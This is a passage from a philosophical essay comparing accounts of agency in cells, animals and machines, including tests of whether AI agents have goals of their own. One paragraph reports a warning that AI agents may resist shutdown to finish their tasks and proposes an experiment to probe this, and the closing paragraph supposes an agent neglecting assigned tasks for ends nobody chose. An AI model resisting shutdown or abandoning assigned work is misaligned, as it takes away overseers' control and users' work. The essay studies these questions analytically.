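3. These activities succeed if they help to maintain the cell and fail if they don't. The cell itself supplies this standard, because its own existence is at stake.
4. A thermostat goes on existing whether or not it keeps the room warm, so the standard by which it fails must come from whoever wants a warm room.

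*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) cites the French anatomist Xavier Bichat's observation that rocks and planets don't get ill, which gives this argument some support. If a planet left its orbit, it would move differently, but nothing would have gone wrong for the planet.

The third step is the weak one. A hurricane also helps to maintain conditions it depends on, since its winds draw in the moist air that feeds them. It dies out over land, but nobody thinks it has made a mistake by going there. So it isn't enough for a system's activity to help keep it in existence.

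### How a cell makes its own parts

Moreno and Mossio answer that a cell has a kind of organisation that a hurricane lacks, which they call closure of constraints. A constraint is something that directs a process without being used up by it, as a pipe directs the flow of water. Water doesn't make pipes, but a cell's processes make the constraints that direct them:

1. The membrane keeps the cell's molecules close enough together to react.
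2. Enzymes speed up particular reactions, which release energy and produce building materials.
3. The cell uses the energy and materials to make new membrane and new enzymes as the old ones wear out.

The loop is closed only in the sense that each constraint depends on others in it. The cell still takes in food and gives off waste. A bacterium's flagella are also part of the loop, because they move the cell towards food, which it uses to make more flagella, among other things. On this account, agency is the part of the cell's organisation that regulates its interactions with its environment.

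This also explains some exclusions that might otherwise look arbitrary. A virus can copy itself only by using a cell's machinery, so Moreno and Mossio don't count it as an agent. Soto and Sonnenschein agree, and also exclude ecosystems, which are very complex and contain agents but don't themselves act.

Closure distinguishes a cell from a hurricane, which has no set of specialised parts that manufacture one another. But it is less clear why this difference should create a norm. If a simple loop of causes can't make it true that a hurricane ought to stay over warm water, someone has to explain why a more complex loop makes it true that a bacterium ought to find food.

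### Defining goals by what a system does

Fulda calls the view just described the organisational account and thinks it gets goals wrong. An animal hunting an insect has a goal, but it won't die if the insect gets away. Failing to reach a goal is therefore different from ceasing to exist. A defender could reply that eating insects keeps the animal alive, and that each hunt serves this purpose.

Fulda's other objection is harder to answer. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle jumps left and right if it jumps right. We can tell which turn the situation calls for from the cheetah's goal, but not from the fact that food keeps cheetahs alive, because either turn might lead to a meal.

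Denis Walsh developed the rival view, the ecological account, which defines a goal by the pattern of a system's behaviour. A system has a repertoire of things it can do, and its surroundings contain affordances, features that help or hinder it. Glucose, for example, is food only for a system that can digest it. A goal is a state that the system reliably reaches by using the behaviours in its repertoire that suit its affordances.

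These definitions are circular, since what counts as a help or a hindrance depends on the goal. Fulda accepts this and compares agency to viscosity. Honey, milk and water consist of different molecules, but physicists can describe how they all flow without mentioning molecules, and then explain separately what makes honey thick. Fulda suggests that we can likewise use the ecological account to describe what agency is, and closure of constraints to explain how cells produce it.

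This division is sensible, but it makes machines harder to exclude. A guided missile follows a dodging aircraft much as a cheetah follows a gazelle. Fulda says the missile's goal is only derivative, because its designers determined it. But if the pattern of behaviour is what makes something a goal, the missile has one, regardless of where the goal came from. Closure can't exclude the missile either, because on this view closure explains agency but doesn't define it.

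### A bias towards life?

If only living things have goals of their own, this condition may replace a bias towards humans with a bias towards life. The organisational account's wording, at least, doesn't exclude non-living things. Only organisms meet the condition at present, but a robot that captured its own energy and made replacements for its parts could too, even if nobody would call it alive.

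Soto and Sonnenschein go further and argue that an organism's functions are inseparable from the materials it is made of, whereas a hammer can be made of anything hard enough. They also stress that every organism comes from an earlier organism, while a flame can start spontaneously. If an agent must have biological materials and ancestors, the wording of the test does favour life.

Whether something is an agent does not seem to depend on its ancestors. Suppose chemists assembled an exact copy of a living bacterium, molecule by molecule. The copy would swim towards sugar and divide just like the original, and it would be strange to say that only the original was doing anything. Nobody can do this yet, and López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that researchers haven't built even one fully autonomous cell from scratch. They regard purposes that arise within a system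 as one sign of agency among several, and they don't think such purposes alone can separate every organism from every possible machine.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also require an agent to use some form of anticipation when it regulates its interactions with its surroundings. Anticipation needn't involve thought. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how *E. coli* prepares for a lack of oxygen when the temperature rises. This is useful when the bacterium enters an animal's gut, which is warm and low in oxygen.

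The organisational account is biased in a subtler way, because it treats survival as the source of every norm. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin and tears its abdomen. Judged by the bee's own survival, stinging is a failure. If we instead count the sting as a success because it protects the colony, then the bee is serving something other than its own continued existence, just as the thermostat does. Yet hardly anyone would deny that stinging is something the bee does.

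### Acting on borrowed goals

Soto and Sonnenschein argue that when machines seem to act, they only express the agency of the people who made them. An AI system can't maintain or reproduce itself, and people design its hardware. It is also unclear whether the system or its creator would judge the success of its actions. A chess program's loss may annoy its programmers, but it makes no difference to the program.

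The case for requiring an agent to have goals of its own is weaker than it looks, because things that plainly act often get their goals from others. A sheepdog herds sheep because breeders selected its ancestors for herding and a farmer trained it. The goal came from people and serves them, but the dog is still the one rounding up the sheep.

Soto and Sonnenschein could reply that the dog, unlike the chess program, also has goals of its own, since it eats, sleeps and heals. They would be right about this difference, but they would also be conceding that the dog can act for a goal it got from someone else. To exclude the chess program, they would have to show that nothing can act for such a goal unless it also has at least one goal of its own.

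For minimal agency, that claim is false, because the program's moves come from its own search, regardless of who wanted it to win. The claim is more plausible if an agent must have a stake in what it does. Soto and Sonnenschein seem to have something like this in mind, since they list sentience among the salient characteristics of organisms. But nobody has shown that bacteria are sentient. If a system must be sentient to have a stake, then maintaining itself isn't enough, and their claim that every cell is an agent needs another defence.

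### Could an electron be an agent?

Barzegar and colleagues define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. To have a model, the system only needs to sort what it receives into categories. Under this definition, an agent doesn't have to be alive or maintain itself.

They say that even a single electron could in principle be an agent, if it categorised its interactions by its position and its spin. A system with no parts and only one property that could vary would be too simple to be one. Whether something is an agent can also depend on how we describe it. An atom might qualify if we treat it as a collection of particles, but not as a single indivisible thing.

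Barzegar and colleagues admit that calling an electron an agent is counterintuitive, but they add that their definition still excludes some systems, unlike a proposal by the physicist Carlo Rovelli that covers everything that interacts. They also rank agents by the complexity of their models. The simplest agents only sort their inputs, more complex ones take account of their own past, and those near the top simulate situations they have never met. An AI agent that drafts a plan and predicts the results would rank far above an electron.

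This account isn't biased towards life, but it leaves very little room for failure. Its only norm is that the model must inform what the system does later. A spam filter makes a mistake by its users' standards when it sends a wedding invitation to the junk folder, but it is hard to say what a mistake by an electron would be. Someone who thinks agents must be able to fail will therefore want a stronger condition. That condition needn't be survival, because the spam filter can fail at its task even though its existence isn't at stake.

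### Testing AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model is a hard case because it pursues goals flexibly but usually gets them from a user. People also disagree about which facts would show that it is an agent.

Horibe and Suzuki look for two processes. A system must summarise its microscopic details in a few larger-scale variables, and those variables must then constrain the details. A rolling stone has neither process. A Watt governor, whose spinning weights close a steam valve when an engine runs too fast, has only the second. Language models have both, since their inner layers condense the text and the condensed version affects what they write next. But Horibe and Suzuki don't count language models as agents, because people set the models' training objectives.

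One proposed test of whether a goal is a system's own is to change the system's circumstances. A bacterium usually swims towards certain sugars and amino acids, but it swims away when they become so concentrated that they threaten its water balance or acidity. If its goal were simply to reach more sugar, it would keep swimming towards the higher concentration. The reversal is good evidence that the behaviour is organised around keeping the cell working, though natural selection could also have produced two separate rules, one for approaching and one for avoiding.

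Horibe and Suzuki's other evidence is less convincing. When experimenters reversed the usual link between warmth and low oxygen, *E. coli* lost much of its tendency to treat one as a sign of the other, but this happened through evolution over many generations. If changes that selection makes to a lineage count in the bacterium's favour, then a program should get the same credit for changes made by retraining.

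A similar experiment could put an AI agent's task in conflict with its continued operation, but the result would need careful interpretation. Chai and Railton (2025) warn in *Agency in Humans and AI* that AI agents may try to avoid being switched off because a shutdown would stop them from reaching their goals. Such an agent would be protecting itself for the sake of its task, whereas on the organisational account a cell's tasks serve its own maintenance. To test whether the agent was protecting itself only for its task, experimenters could arrange for another system to finish the task after the shutdown. If the agent still resisted, the task would no longer explain its resistance.

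Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look instead at how a system handles information. They distinguish three classes:

- A Class I system has no memory and simply reacts to its present input.
- A Class II system has a memory but processes its inputs by a fixed rule.
- A Class III system changes its rule in response to what it has done.

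If *I* is the input, *R* the output and ε random noise, the simplest Class III system obeys

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + εₜ and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

Here *T* is the rule that turns inputs into outputs, and *G* determines how that rule changes. Kagan and colleagues think every agent must belong to Class III, but they don't think belonging to it is enough.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class, fed it a signal that rose and fell regularly, and plotted its output against its input. The Class I device produced two straight lines. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on what has passed through it before. It traced the same loop repeatedly, which showed that its output depended on its past. The Class III device was a memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity, and its loop gradually drifted. They interpret this drift as a measurable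 sign that the rule itself is changing.

The classes are harder to apply than they appear from the graphs. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as examples of both Class I and Class II. The "thermostat" in their Class I simulation follows a timer regardless of its input, so it doesn't respond to temperature as a thermostat does. A real thermostat with two temperature limits has 1 bit of memory and should belong to Class II.

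They don't say which class language models belong to, and their definitions allow two answers. The numbers set by a language model's training usually stay the same while people use it. If we treat those numbers as the rule, an AI agent built on the model belongs to Class II. But the agent also adds its own outputs to the text it works from, which changes how it responds later. If we count that text as part of the rule, the agent belongs to Class III. The same choice arises for any Class III system. *G* doesn't change, so if we treat *T* as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows one fixed rule.

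Passing this test also wouldn't show that a system has goals of its own. The drifting memristor adjusts itself towards target values that Kagan and colleagues chose.

Chai and Railton, whose University of Michigan working paper they updated in July 2026, don't look for a single threshold. They give each system a profile of seven capacities, any of which it may have to a greater or lesser degree:

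1. representing its surroundings, its own state and its options;
2. having or acquiring goals;
3. forming expectations about how well each option would serve them;
4. choosing between options;
5. planning a series of steps and monitoring progress;
6. learning when results differ from expectations;
7. doing all this without outside control.

A sponge larva has a low profile. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path, but it has none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the robot are agents.

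On this account, the evidence is in the steps the user doesn't specify. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy a cinema ticket for this evening. If it checks the showings, reads reviews and picks a film like others she has enjoyed, it is planning and choosing. If she hates the film and the agent picks differently next time, it has also learned.

Kagan and colleagues cite Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) for the idea that agency involves goal-directedness, which we can test by putting obstacles in a system's way. If the cinema's website is down and the agent finds another site that sells the ticket, this suggests that it is pursuing a goal, but not that the goal is its own.

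Chai and Railton say that "for now" humans mostly set the final goals of AI agents, and the agents form only the sub-goals. But they don't think an agent must get its goals from someone else, and they point out that humans and other animals revise even their final goals. If an AI agent repeatedly neglected its assigned tasks to pursue an end that no user or designer had chosen, that would be evidence that it had a goal of its own. The goal may have come from its training, but a bacterium's goal of finding food came from natural selection, and we don't usually think this makes it someone else's.
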